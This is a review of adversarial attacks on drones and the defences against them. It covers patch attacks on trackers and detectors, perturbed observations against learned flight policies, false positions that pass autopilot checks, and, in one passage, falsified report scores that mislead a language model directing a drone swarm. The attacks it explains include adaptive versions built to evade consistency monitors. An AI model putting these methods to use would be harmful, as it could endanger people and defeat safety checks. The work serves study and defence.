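Drift becomes clear only by comparison with a known position, which satellite positioning provides outdoors. The satellite error is usually 2 to 5 metres and can reach 10 metres or more near buildings, according to Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos (2026), in *Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques*, from the GuardAI project. A drift of 1% of the distance flown would stay within a 10-metre error for a kilometre, while the 61% error from the simulated patch would exceed it after about 16 metres. Satellite signals are weak or absent inside buildings, in tunnels and between tall buildings, and an attacker can falsify them. If the camera and the satellite receiver disagree, the drone needs a third source to tell which is wrong.

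Matching the drone's pictures to satellite photographs could provide that source. Pikoulis and colleagues describe a method that starts from a rough satellite position and downloads the photograph of that area. A neural network finds matching points in the two images, keeping a pair only if each point is the other's best match. The software then adjusts the drone's position and heading until the matched points line up as well as possible. To test it, the team took drone images with precisely measured positions and added random errors of up to 10 metres north–south and east–west and 15 degrees in heading. They published three examples:

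| Example | Position error before | Position error after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.47 m | 5.56 m | 26% |
| 2 | 7.25 m | 0.86 m | 88% |
| 3 | 8.73 m | 3.27 m | 63% |

The average reduction over all the samples was about 50%. In the third example, the heading error fell only from 14.6 to 13.1 degrees. These are preliminary results on random position errors, and the team didn't attack the images or add drift from visual odometry. To work as an alarm, the method would need a threshold above its own error. With a threshold of 6 metres, just above the error in the worst example, it would detect a 1% drift only after 600 metres.

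The check also has to run before the drift becomes large, because the downloaded photograph covers the true position only if the starting estimate is within about 10 to 15 metres of it. The same report tests a related method for cars, which on one route halved a 5-metre starting error but reduced a 15-metre error by only a fifth.

Map matching can't help inside a warehouse, and it is likely to work poorly over water, in darkness or over ground that has changed since the satellite photograph was taken. Its advantage outdoors is that a camera pointing down doesn't see a patch on a wall, though an attacker could still place a pattern on the ground to mislead the matching network. *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* (2025) examines such attacks on systems that recognise places from images, and detectors meant to limit the harm. Pikoulis and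 colleagues propose cleaning both the drone image and the satellite image before matching them, but have not yet tested this under attack.

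## Perturbed observations against learned flight policies

A drone can also learn to fly by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out flight commands, usually in a simulator, and receives a reward after each one, such as a few points for moving closer to the goal or a penalty for a crash. It gradually learns a policy $\pi$, a function that turns the drone's latest observation $o_t$ into a command $a_t$. Training looks for the policy with the highest total reward over a whole flight:

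$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

An attacker who adds a perturbation $\delta_t$ to the observation changes the command, and the command helps to determine the drone's next state $s_{t+1}$:

$$a_t = \pi(o_t + \delta_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

The function $f$ represents the physics of flight. Each state depends on the one before, so a single perturbed observation affects the rest of the flight. Suppose an attack adds 30 degrees per second to the turning rate of a drone flying at 1.5 metres per second. After one second the drone is heading 30 degrees off course and moving sideways at 0.75 metres per second. If the attack then stops, the policy can usually steer back, unless an obstacle is already too close.

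### An obstacle course in simulation

In *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hickling, Aouf and Spencer (2022) attacked a policy that steers a drone through obstacles in the AirSim simulator. The drone started 20 metres short of two possible goals, one on each side of the centre line. The policy received the distance and bearing to the goal, and depth images in which each pixel's brightness represents a distance measured by LiDAR. It output a forward speed of up to 1.5 metres per second and a turning rate of up to 45 degrees per second.

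The attack was white-box and changed only the depth images. It used the basic iterative method, which repeats FGSM in small steps, and it ran for five consecutive time steps starting at a random moment. The paper's abstract reports that it cut the completion rate from 97% to 35%, but those two figures come from different systems:

| Test | Course completed |
|---|---|
| No attack, repelling field on | 97% |
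| No attack, repelling field off | 80% |
| Attack, repelling field off | 35% |

The repelling field is a fixed rule that turns the drone away from nearby obstacles, whatever the policy outputs. Hickling and colleagues switched it off during the attack because they assumed an attacked drone can't locate obstacles. The attack itself therefore accounts for a drop in successful flights from 80% to 35%, a relative loss of 56%, which is the figure in the paper's conclusion. A drone that located obstacles with a separate sensor could keep the field on, but the experiment didn't measure how many crashes that would prevent.

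The perturbation may also have been larger than it looked. Hickling and colleagues chose a strength of 1 with 20 steps and describe the resulting distortion as almost imperceptible. If 1 means one brightness level out of 255, as their explanation of FGSM suggests, each step changes a distance by 39 centimetres, because the depth image's scale runs from 0 to 100 metres. Their formula doesn't limit the total change, so 20 steps could change a distance by up to 7.8 metres. An obstacle 2 metres away could then appear almost 10 metres away, while its pixels stayed in the darkest tenth of the scale. For a depth image, giving the perturbation's size in metres would be more informative than saying whether a person can see it.

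The effect on the turning rate depended heavily on the distance to the obstacle. These figures are for a drone with the goal straight ahead:

| Distance to obstacle | Change in turning rate |
|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 0°/s |
| 1.5 m | 62°/s |
| 2.0 m | 53°/s |
| 2.5 m | 31°/s |
| 3.0 m | 25°/s |

The policy turns more sharply as an obstacle gets closer, which gives the attack a larger command to change. At 1 metre the obstacle fills the image, and the attack had no effect at any strength. By then even a correct command may come too late to avoid the obstacle, because at full speed the drone covers the last metre in two thirds of a second and can turn only 30 degrees in that time.

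Stronger perturbations didn't always work better. Hickling and colleagues counted an attack on one observation as successful if it changed the turning rate by at least 30 degrees per second, a third of the full range. In their chart, the success rate peaked at about 61% and fell when the distortion became severe. A policy always outputs some command, so a ruined image produces a more or less arbitrary one, which may be close to the original.

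### Two detectors that read the policy's reasons

Hickling and colleagues built two detectors for the attack rather than retraining the policy to resist it. Both use Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a result among the players who contributed to it. Here the result is the turning rate and the players are the policy's inputs. On a normal flight, the right edge of a column contributes to a right turn and the left edge to a left turn. The team expected an attack to shift these contributions from the edges toward the pixels it changed.

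One detector uses a convolutional network to analyze the contribution of every pixel. The other uses an LSTM, a network that retains information across a sequence, to analyze the contributions of a small hidden layer in the policy over ten time steps.

| | Pixel detector | Hidden-layer detector |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions per time step | 163,840 | 48 |
| Accuracy in testing | 80% | 90% |
| Time to compute the contributions | 13.3 s | 0.019 s |
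| Time to reach a decision | 0.162 s | 0.001 s |

The pixel detector takes about as long to make one decision as the drone takes to fly the whole course. The paper's text gives an even longer calculation time, about 21 seconds. The hidden-layer detector can check every step. The 91% in the abstract is the hidden-layer detector's score on validation data.

The team's procedure stops the drone when the detector raises an alarm, and 90% accuracy per step is still low for that use. If the detector is equally accurate on normal and attacked observations, it raises a false alarm on one normal step in ten. With independent errors, only 35% of unattacked flights would get through ten steps without stopping ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$). The true share should be higher, because successive decisions share most of their data and errors therefore probably cluster. Waiting for several alarms in a row would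 reduce false stops, but the attack in these tests lasted only five steps.

Hickling and colleagues tested the detectors only on the kind of attack used to train them. An adaptive attack would try to change the turning rate while keeping the contributions close to normal. Hickling's team acknowledges that it has no way to recover the correct command after an alarm.

### Training against gradually stronger perturbations

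Adversarial training aims to keep the policy working during an attack, so that the drone doesn't have to stop. In *Curriculum-Guided Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for Secure UAV Deconfliction under Observation-Space Attacks*, Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) made the perturbations stronger in stages. Their simulated drone has to reach a goal without coming too close to other aircraft. Its observation consists of nine numbers that give the goal's relative position, the nearest aircraft's relative position and that aircraft's velocity. The drone gets its data on other aircraft from ADS-B, a radio system in which aircraft broadcast their positions without encryption or proof of identity.

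The policy trains together with a critic, a second network $Q$ that estimates the total future reward of a command. The critic's temporal-difference error compares its estimate before a step with the reward received plus its estimate afterwards:

$$e_t = r_t + \gamma\, Q(o_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) - Q(o_t, a_t)$$

If the critic expects a total of 10, then receives 1 and expects 8 from there, the error is about −1. Perturbed observations upset these estimates, and since the policy learns from the critic, its commands get worse too. The training works as follows:

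1. Train an ordinary policy without attacks.
2. Train a more robust policy alongside an adversary network that controls a share $\alpha$ of every command. The team chose a share of 10%.
3. Use PGD to perturb the observations within a small budget, and record the critic's errors on them.
4. Adjust the critic so that these errors have nearly the same distribution as at the previous stage.
5. Raise the budget by 0.25 and repeat.

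Step 4 uses the Wasserstein distance to measure the difference between two distributions. For two equally long lists of errors, this is the average gap between corresponding values after both lists are sorted. The lists 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2, 0.5, 1.1 have gaps of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so their distance is 0.2. When the team raised the budget by 1 or 2 at a time instead of in smaller stages, the resulting policies earned less reward under an attack not used in training.

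The table gives the average reward per flight under PGD with two budgets and under an attack that falsifies the drone's own position by 0.05 units at every step. The route is about 13 units long. Rewards closer to zero are better.

| Policy | PGD, budget 4 | PGD, budget 5 | False position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | −52.9 | −50.6 | −71.2 |
| Graded training | −49.4 | −47.8 | −60.1 |
| Penalty for changing commands under perturbation | −55.7 | −54.4 | −363.1 |
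| Adversarial meta-learning | −59.0 | −59.9 | −327.8 |
| Adversary sometimes takes over the command | −74.3 | −72.5 | −248.0 |
| Adversary blends into every command | −89.0 | −73.2 | −307.1 |

Graded training has the best score in all three columns, beating the undefended policy by 5% to 7% under PGD and by 16% under the false position. The other four defences did worse than the undefended policy in all three columns, and under the false position their losses were several times as large. They may be poor defences for this task, or the team may not have trained them well. The appendix gives the training length for the method in the third row as 40 episodes in one place and 100 in another.

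Five of the six policies also scored slightly better under the larger PGD budget. A larger budget still allows every smaller perturbation, so a perfect attack could never be less effective with it. The differences may be due to chance, but they suggest that the attack was no longer finding stronger perturbations.

The offset in the false position is far smaller than the PGD budgets but does more damage. A constant offset of 0.05 units would hardly matter, because the drone only has to come within 0.5 units of the goal to count as having arrived. The error most likely accumulates with each step, as drift in visual position does. Over the 500 steps allowed, it could reach 25 units, about twice the length of the route.

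Reward is only a rough guide to safety here. As printed, the penalty for entering an obstacle's zone is largest at the edge and falls to zero at the centre, so a direct hit is penalised less than a near miss, though this may be a misprint. Panda and colleagues also counted conflicts, in which the drone comes too close to an obstacle, and report over 30% fewer of them. In a revised version of the paper, the graded policy completed 99–100% of missions under a fixed false-position attack, compared with 20–24% for the best robust alternative. A mission counts as complete if the drone reaches its goal within 500 steps, even if it has a conflict on the way.

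The paper also offers a mathematical proof that robustness carries over to unfamiliar attacks, but the proof has a gap. It assumes that if two sets of observations produce similar critic errors, the observations must be similar. The usual rule guarantees only the converse, that similar observations produce similar errors. An observation has nine numbers and an error has one, so very different observations can produce the same error. The evidence for transfer to new attacks therefore comes from the simulation, where the policy trained on PGD coped better with false positions.

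### Switching between several policies

Panda and Guo (2025), in *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, keep several policies and choose among them during the flight. They trained four robust policies in which an adversary controls 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of every command, and added an ordinary one. For each policy $k$, they measured how far an attack shifts the critic's estimates from their normal distribution. This shift, $d_k$, becomes a probability of success:

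$$p_k = c\,\frac{d_{\min}}{d_k}$$

The policy with the smallest shift, $d_{\min}$, gets the highest probability, and $c$ is a constant. If three policies have shifts of 2, 4 and 8, the second gets half the first's probability and the third gets a quarter of it.

Discounted Thompson sampling then chooses a policy. It counts each policy's successes and failures, draws a random success rate from the range that fits those counts, and selects the policy with the highest draw. Policies with short records have wide ranges, so the method still tries them occasionally. At every step it multiplies the old counts by 0.8, which reduces a result's weight to about a tenth after ten steps. The choice can therefore change quickly when the attack changes.

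The best policy depended only slightly on the attack's strength. The policy trained with a 20% adversary had the smallest shift at a budget of 1, and the one trained with a 30% adversary did best from 1.5 to 2.5. Switching between policies can't gain much if one of them is nearly always best.

In simulated flights among four moving obstacles, Panda and Guo used 50-step PGD attacks with budgets of 2 and 2.5. Their method produced around 5% more conflict-free flights than ordinary adversarial training and around 10% more than one of the other robust methods. The 5% difference is at most five flights in a set of 100, which could easily be chance. Ordinary adversarial training also gave more consistent results from flight to flight, although its routes earned less reward.

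That comparison put ordinary adversarial training at a disadvantage. Panda and Guo trained it with single-step FGSM at a budget of 1 and tested it with an attack at least twice as strong, but prepared the switching method on budgets up to 2.5. Training the ordinary method with PGD at the same budgets would show whether switching adds anything. The switching method also has a practical problem, because its measure of success compares the critic's estimates for clean and attacked observations, and a drone under attack receives only the attacked ones.

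Both papers call their methods antifragile, a word for systems that improve under stress. Testing that claim requires the trained policy's score without an attack, which neither paper reports. The closest evidence comes from training, where rewards fell and became less predictable as the adversary's share grew. But the adversary was interfering during those flights, so those rewards don't show how much the defence reduces performance in normal operation.

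The budgets are also unrealistic. Panda and Guo first divide each number in the observation by its standard deviation, so a budget of 2.5 allows it to change by up to 2.5 standard deviations. If the graded training uses the same scale, as its algorithm suggests, its budgets of 4 and 5 would push the numbers far outside their normal range. Simple plausibility checks should catch many such changes.

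### False positions that pass the autopilot's checks

Jung and colleagues studied an attacker who has to get past such checks. The target, a learned policy much like the one Hickling and colleagues attacked, takes a depth image and the distance and direction to the goal as inputs. The attacker leaves the image unchanged and falsifies the satellite position, which makes the goal appear to be somewhere else.

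A false position can cause a collision even when the depth image shows the obstacle correctly, because one network balances avoiding obstacles against reaching the goal. Hickling and colleagues observed this balance in an unattacked flight. As the drone went around an obstacle, the bearing contributed a turn back toward the goal, and the depth image an opposing turn that kept it clear. If a false position strengthens the pull toward the goal, the policy may turn the drone into the obstacle. Jung and colleagues add that the position data enter the network late and directly, while the image passes through many layers first, so the position has a relatively large influence on the command.

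The same position error has more effect near the goal. A sideways error of 2 metres changes the goal's apparent direction by about 6 degrees at a distance of 20 metres and 27 degrees at 4 metres. An error small enough to look like ordinary satellite positioning noise can therefore matter a good deal in the last part of a flight.

PX4's checks limit the range of false positions it accepts, but Jung and colleagues still caused collisions within that range. The attacker also needs to estimate the drone's position and view well enough to predict the policy's response.

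The checks can't simply be stricter, because real satellite readings contain errors that the autopilot has to tolerate. A safer design would keep obstacle avoidance separate from navigation. A rule like Hickling and colleagues' repelling field, working from the depth sensor alone, could override any command that leads toward a nearby obstacle. The false position could still send the drone the wrong way, but would be less likely to cause a crash.

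### Corrupted sensors and overwritten commands

*ARMOR* (2025) describes a defence against false sensor readings, including false satellite positions. It trains a policy on a compact summary of the drone's physical state instead of the raw readings. During training, a "teacher" network produces this summary using information about the attack that a real drone wouldn't have. A "student" network learns to produce nearly the same summary from the recent history of sensor readings alone, and the drone uses the student network in flight. The history helps because a false reading may look normal by itself but not fit the motion before it, although a slow, smooth deviation is harder to recognise this way.

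*ASGARD* covers attacks that overwrite the policy's output commands. Robust training does not protect against these attacks, since the policy's own commands never reach the motors. A drone that is also exposed to false positions needs both robust training and command protection, because protecting the commands does not help when a false position makes the policy itself compute the wrong command.

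### When a language model sets the priorities

Some experimental systems use a language model to direct a group of drones. The model uses the drones' reports to rank the sites to visit, while ordinary software flies each drone. In 2026, researchers studying such swarms described how an attacker can lower the priority of urgent sites by scaling the numbers in the reports.

Suppose three sites have urgency scores of 9, 6 and 4. If an attacker halves the first site's score to 4.5, that site drops to second place. Halving all three scores would leave the order unchanged but could still cause harm if the system sends help only to sites above a fixed score, such as 5. In either case, every score stays within the normal range, and the drones fly safely along the routes they receive.

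As in bridge inspection, monitoring only the flights would miss the attack. Comparing reports from two drones that observed the same site would expose it if the attacker controls only one drone. Spot checks of low-priority sites would also help if the system keeps the original images.

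## FlyTrap and attacks on target-tracking drones

Many consumer drones can follow a person or a car that the user selects on a screen. Most tracking drones estimate distance only from the target's size in the image, unlike the person-following network on the Crazyflie, which estimates a position in metres. *FlyTrap*, which a team at the University of California, Irvine presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, exploits this. The person being followed opens an umbrella with a pattern that makes the drone fly closer, so the attack doesn't need a second drone to carry the pattern.

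### How a tracking drone keeps its distance

The user draws a box around the target in one image. A neural network called a single-object tracker stores the boxed area as a template and searches each new frame for the best match near the target's last position. It proposes several boxes, each with a confidence score, and passes the best one to the controller. The controller turns or shifts the drone to keep the box centred, and moves the drone forward or back to keep the box the same size.

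For a simple camera, an object of height $s$ at distance $d$ has a height in pixels of

$$p = \frac{f\,s}{d}$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. Take a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a person 1.7 metres tall who stands 10 metres away when the user starts the tracking. The box is 170 pixels high, and the controller will try to keep it at that height.

If an attack makes the tracker draw its box around a region only 0.85 metres high, the box shrinks to 85 pixels at 10 metres, as if the person had walked away to 20 metres. The drone flies forward until the box is 170 pixels high again, which happens at 5 metres. Halving the height of the tracked region therefore halves the distance. To bring the drone within 0.5 metres, the region would have to be only 8.5 centimetres high.

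Some controllers hold the area of the box constant instead of its height. If the box keeps its shape, half the height means a quarter of the area, so the distance changes with the square root of the area.

### From tracked video to a crashed drone

Most early attacks on trackers altered video. *A Pluggable Solution For Robust UAV Tracking Against Attacks* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes several, including the Cooling-Shrinking Attack, which lowers the tracker's score for the target and shrinks the bounding box, and Ad²Attack, which adds its perturbation as it resizes the frame. Other researchers used television screens, printed paper and projectors, which are hard to use outdoors against a drone's camera. According to *FlyTrap*, none of this work considered that a drone controls its own distance from the target.

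In 2022, Yoon and colleagues used malware on the video stream to attack moving vehicles. The vehicles used an object detector to find their target and steered to keep the target's bounding box centred and within a certain size range. One part of the attack used reinforcement learning to find where a false box would mislead the vehicle most, and another generated the perturbation in a single pass. A switch estimated for each frame whether the attack was likely to work. The table compares this attack with an older method that optimises the perturbation separately for each frame. Each figure comes from 50 simulated runs.

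| Simulation | Collisions without attack | Collisions, frame-by-frame method | Collisions, learned attack | Frames the learned attack changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone flying to a car | 0% | 0% | 52% | 55% |
| Cars and trucks | 0% | 0% | 20% | 43% |
| Following a car | 0% | 30% | 76% | 73% |
| Following a car in traffic | 6% | 4% | 10% | 50% |

The frame-by-frame method needed about a second per perturbation, so its changes usually arrived too late, even though its scale factor in the first three simulations let it change pixels 16 times as much as the learned attack could. The learned attack was rewarded for moving the vehicle away from its target or to one side, not for causing collisions. In the traffic simulation, it more than doubled the attacker's final reward, so its low collision rate there doesn't mean that it failed.

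Yoon and colleagues also attacked a real DJI Tello that was following a bottle indoors. The attack trained during the flight, and the drone crashed after ten minutes. They describe one demonstration and don't report how many attempts they made, so it's unclear how often the attack would work.

### Shrinking the box again and again

An attacker who wants the drone to come very close faces a problem that doesn't arise on stored video. If the tracker locks onto a region of fixed size, the drone stops approaching once that region fills the box and holds its distance, which is 5 metres in the example above.

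FlyTrap's progressive objective deals with this by simulating the approach. Starting from a recorded image, the program generates the camera's view from a series of shorter distances and optimises one pattern to shrink the box further at each. The drone then never reaches a distance at which the box is the right size. For example, at 5 metres the tracker might switch to a region 0.425 metres high, which draws the drone to 2.5 metres, where the tracker switches to a smaller region. When the team filmed printed umbrellas from 2 to 8 metres away, the box shrank relative to the umbrella as the camera came closer. With patterns made without the progressive objective, the ratio hardly changed.

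*FlyTrap* includes a theorem on how small the box must be to pull the drone to a given distance:

$$d_{\text{final}} = \lambda\, r\, d_0$$

Here $d_0$ is the starting distance, $r$ is the size of the box relative to the umbrella, and $\lambda$ is the size of the umbrella relative to the person. The paper defines $r$ as a ratio of areas but uses it in the proof as a ratio of lengths. If the umbrella and person are equally large and the box covers a quarter of the umbrella's area, the formula predicts that a drone starting at 10 metres will stop at 2.5 metres, but it would actually stop at 5 metres. The paper's remark that a ratio of 0.5 halves the distance also overstates the effect if the ratio is of areas, because the drone would still be at 71% of its starting distance.

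The team also constrained the attack to look plausible to a monitor. For spatial consistency, the false box must have the shape of a person, and other networks given the same image must also detect a person there. For temporal consistency, the box must shrink gradually, as it would if someone were walking away.

### Tests on recorded video

The team recorded four people at several outdoor locations, producing 23 videos for computing patterns and 25 for testing, with about 25,500 frames in all. An attack on a frame counted as successful if the box lay entirely inside the umbrella, was smaller than a set share of the umbrella's area, and had a confidence score above a threshold. The share and the threshold each ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, and the reported score is the average success rate over all combinations. A pattern that always shrank the box to half the umbrella's area with full confidence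 would score 5/9, or about 56%.

As a control, the team used a photograph of the tracked person on the umbrella, which the flying-patch experiments lacked. Averaged over four trackers, the scores were:

| Test videos | Photograph | FlyTrap with progressive objective |
|---|---|---|
| Same people and places as in training | 36.0% | 53.6% |
| New place | 27.3% | 61.8% |
| New person | 15.0% | 56.6% |
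| New person and new place | 12.6% | 34.0% |

Without the progressive objective, FlyTrap scored 33.9% in the first row, slightly worse than the photograph. Even with the objective, it did marginally worse than the photograph on one of the four trackers. The optimised pattern's main advantage is that it also works on people and places the attacker has not filmed. It scored higher in a new place than in a familiar one, probably because some test videos were easier than others, as each row after the first includes only six or seven videos.

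### A perfect score with a hand-carried drone

For the white-box closed-loop trials, the team built a tracking drone and printed six umbrellas, two of them made with the progressive objective. For safety and to make distances easier to measure, a person carried the drone towards the umbrella instead of flying it, stopping when the bounding box had regained its original size. The team tested each umbrella once from each of seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres, using the same location and person as in the training videos.

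The goals were to bring the drone within 9 metres, where a net gun can catch it; within 6 metres, where a projector can blind or mislead its depth cameras; and within 0.5 metres, where it can hit the umbrella.

| Umbrellas | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two with the progressive objective | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| Four without it | 28 of 28 | 27 of 28 | 0 of 28 |

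The last column is the strongest evidence for the progressive objective. The 9-metre column is much weaker evidence because some trials began within 9 metres (four of the seven, if the starting distances were a metre apart).

The 100% success rate shows that the tracker's errors would keep commanding the drone forward. However, the drone was carried, so the rate does not account for flight, when a drone tilts as it accelerates, may overshoot or lose the target, and can brake for an obstacle. Even if carrying the drone were a perfect substitute for flying it, seven successes in seven trials per umbrella would be compatible with a true success rate of around 60%.

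### Flights with three commercial drones

The team then flew three commercial products whose tracking software it didn't know, ten times each. Only one of its umbrellas worked on all three, and that one was made without the progressive objective. This fits the digital tests, in which patterns made without the objective scored 13.1% on trackers they were not computed for, compared with 4.0% for patterns made with it. The flights therefore confirm that the weakness exists in real products, but they don't test the method behind the perfect white-box score.

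| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | started inside | started inside | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | started inside | started inside | 8 of 10 |

The two small drones failed to reach the umbrella in six of 20 flights, even though they had only about 2 metres to cover. The Mini 4 Pro never came within 0.5 metres. The team suspects the Mini 4 Pro checks the state of its tracker more carefully than the cheaper models do, and its obstacle sensors may also have helped keep it away.

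A recording of the Mini 4 Pro's control screen shows the tracking box locked onto part of the umbrella while the drone flew forward at 5 metres per second and descended at 2.5. At that speed, a drone weighing just under 250 grams has about 4 joules of kinetic energy, about 200 times as much as the Crazyflie in the flying-patch experiments. Its spinning propellers are also moving towards someone's head and hands.

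None of the three drones reacted to a plain black umbrella in ten tests, so hiding the person behind an umbrella is not enough to draw a drone in. The team's other patterned umbrellas also failed, which suggests that the particular pattern matters. The team didn't test the photograph on the drones, which would have been the best way to find out whether an unoptimised image can draw in a commercial drone.

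### Would anyone notice?

The team surveyed 200 people in the United States, showing them a video of a crowd in which one person held an umbrella on a day without rain. Of the 200, 116 didn't notice the umbrella, 65 noticed it but paid little attention, and 19 found it interesting. Asked separately, 158 said that using an umbrella on a dry day was not abnormal.

The participants then compared the FlyTrap umbrella with eight ordinary ones. It tied for third place as the most eye-catching, but only ten people chose it as the most suspicious, fewer than the 22 or so expected if everyone had picked at random. This is a weak test, because an umbrella can look suspicious without being the most suspicious of the nine. The study also asked about bystanders, but the drone's operator is the person most likely to notice the attack, because the operator can see on the screen that the target has turned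 an umbrella towards the camera and that the box has shrunk.

### What consistency checks can reveal

A consistency check compares the tracker's output with something else that should agree with it. The team tested three published checks, each with a version of the attack designed to evade it:

| Check | What it compares | Alarms, ordinary FlyTrap | Alarms, adapted FlyTrap | Alarms, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
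| PercepGuard | Whether the box moves like a pedestrian over ten frames | 60.7% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| VOGUES | Whether a detector and a pose estimator agree with the tracker | 88.8% | 52.4% | 3.7%, or 66.3% with an ordinary umbrella |
| VisionGuard | Whether the drone's own motion is smooth | not reported | no alarm | depends on the threshold |

The adaptive attacks lost little or no effectiveness. The average success score on the test videos was 54% for the original pattern, 57% for the version adapted to PercepGuard, and 48% for the version adapted to VOGUES.

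VOGUES still raised an alarm about half the time, but it did so even more often for an ordinary umbrella. Its usefulness therefore depends on how the drone responds to an alarm. If the drone stops tracking, umbrellas would often interrupt it on rainy days. False alarms are easier to accept if they only keep the drone from coming closer. The VisionGuard result is weak evidence because it comes from one simulated attack of about 130 samples.

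Khazraei and colleagues, whose simulated attack falsifies camera images and sensor readings together, tested it on a drone that followed a vehicle, or landed on it, by means of a square marker on top. The attack keeps a running record $s_t$ of how far it has moved the drone from its proper state, and updates it with the drone's own flight model $f$:

$$s_{t+1} = f(\hat{x}_t, u_t) - f(\hat{x}_t - s_t,\, u_t)$$

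Here $\hat{x}_t$ is the attacker's estimate of the drone's true state and $u_t$ is the motor command. At each step, the attack subtracts the effect of $s_t$ from the sensor readings and redraws the marker at the place and size it would have if the drone were still on course.

Two anomaly detectors were set to raise false alarms 1% of the time. When the attack falsified both images and sensor readings, they still raised alarms only about 1% of the time, although the drone ended up as much as 3 metres off course while following the vehicle and 1 metre off while landing. When the attack falsified only the images, a statistical detector caught a deviation of 0.4 metres 79% of the time in one task and 65% in the other. Making the initial deviation ten times larger raised the detection rate from about 1% to between 26% and 79%, depending on the task and the detector, while a smaller initial deviation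 took longer to have an effect.

FlyTrap's umbrella can't alter satellite readings, but it may not need to, because satellite positioning doesn't show where the followed person is standing. The drone flies forward as its controller commanded, so its motion sensor readings match the commands.

A check on the drone's distance estimate has to use something that the pattern can't change. One candidate is the angle at which the camera looks down at the target. A drone flying 4 metres above the target's centre looks down at about 22 degrees from a horizontal distance of 10 metres, and at about 39 degrees from 5 metres. If the distance estimated from the bounding box is 10 metres but the angle corresponds to 5, at least one of the estimates is wrong. This works only on fairly level ground, and the team didn't test it. A depth-sensor rule like Hickling and colleagues' repelling field would be simpler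 and could prevent the collision, but it wouldn't keep the drone out of range of a net.

### Cleaning each frame before the tracker sees it

*FlyTrap* doubts that existing defences can protect the network itself. It reports no known adversarial training or certified defence specifically for single-object trackers, since most such work deals with wrong labels. Random changes to the image, such as resizing, don't help much against a pattern already optimised to survive them. An earlier defence for trackers removes noise by repeated gradient steps during the flight, which *FlyTrap* considers too slow for a drone. A slow tracker also loses its target more easily, because it searches near the last known position.

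In *A Robust UAV Tracking Solution in the Adversarial Environment*, Jia, Li and Yuan (2024) trained a network to turn attacked frames back into clean ones in a single pass. The training loss also penalises differences between the tracker's scores and boxes on the cleaned frame and those on the original. Under attack, the network restored precision to 97.4% of its normal value on average. Precision is the share of frames in which the centre of the tracker's box is within 20 pixels of the true centre.

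The method also detects attacks. A second network produces an artificially attacked copy of the cleaned frame. If the incoming frame resembles that copy more than it resembles the cleaned frame, the software raises an alarm. It detected 98.9% of the attacks that had noticeably displaced the box and raised false alarms on 4.23% of clean frames.

The 2025 version by Jia and colleagues also compares the tracker's internal features, because some attacks distort these without targeting the final box. Against one such attack, it restored the precision of the SiamRPN++ tracker to 92.7% of normal, about nine percentage points more than the 2024 version. Against SPARK, an attack the team had not used in training, it restored the same tracker's precision to 95–98% of normal. Performance on clean video stayed within about 5% of its usual level.

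The trade-off is a lower frame rate, which fell from 40 to 12 frames a second on a powerful onboard computer. A drone approaching at 5 metres per second then covers 42 centimetres between frames instead of 12.5. At 12 frames a second, the 2024 detector's false-alarm rate would also produce one false alarm every two seconds.

Neither version, in its current form, is likely to stop FlyTrap. Both were trained to remove faint pixel changes, but the umbrella is a real object, and an accurate reconstruction of the scene should contain it. The 2025 version also needs a new loss function for transformer-based trackers whose outputs have a different form. Neither paper tests an adaptive attack that computes its gradients through the cleaning network and the tracker together.

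While FlyTrap pulls a drone in, the predicted box shrinks but can stay centred on the person, so a test of precision alone might count nearly every frame as correct. Both papers also report the overlap between the predicted box and the true one, which would reveal the shrinkage.

### The makers, and people who are being followed

The FlyTrap team reported the weakness to DJI and HoverAir before publishing. Neither the paper nor the conference slides mention a reply or a fix from either company. The slides list adversarial training and certified defences for trackers, fast enough to run on a drone, as the next steps.

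*FlyTrap* also notes that the attacker may be acting in self-defense. Police and border guards use tracking drones, but so do stalkers, and a person being followed could use the same technique to capture the drone and identify its pilot from the flight logs. Making the drone lose its target would help less, because the pilot can select the person again.

If the method fails for someone in that position, the pilot might realise that the person has noticed the drone. In four of ten flights, the Mini 4 Pro stayed out of range of a net. When the method works, it brings the drone towards the person it is meant to protect, and the experiments didn't measure the risk of injury. A manufacturer that fixes the weakness would also make it harder for people to defend themselves this way.

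## Hiding objects from drone detectors at different heights

FlyTrap's umbrella works on a drone that already has a target. Many drones must first find their targets with an object detector, a neural network that draws a box around each car or person in a picture and gives the box a confidence score. The software drops every box that scores below a threshold such as 0.4. If a patch lowers the score for a car or person below the threshold, a drone counting traffic or searching for survivors will miss that car or person.

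Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas (2023), in *Towards a Robust Adversarial Patch Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection*, optimised a patch $P$ for this by minimising

$$L(P) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{conf}_i \cdot \mathrm{obj}_i + \alpha\,L_{\mathrm{smooth}}(P) + \beta\,L_{\mathrm{colour}}(P)$$

The first term is the detector's average confidence that an object is present and belongs to the right class. The other two favour smooth patterns and muted colours, which print better and attract less attention.

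### How many pixels a patch covers

Objects look small from the air, and a patch on an object looks even smaller. Suppose a camera with a lens equivalent to 24 millimetres on a full-frame camera points straight down and records pictures 1,920 pixels wide. Each picture then covers a strip of ground 1.5 times as wide as the drone's altitude. Detectors often shrink the picture before processing it, and Shrestha and colleagues used a width of 640 pixels.

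| | From 50 m | From 90 m |
|---|---|---|
| Width of ground in view | 75 m | 135 m |
| One-metre square patch, full picture | 25.6 × 25.6 pixels (655) | 14.2 × 14.2 pixels (202) |
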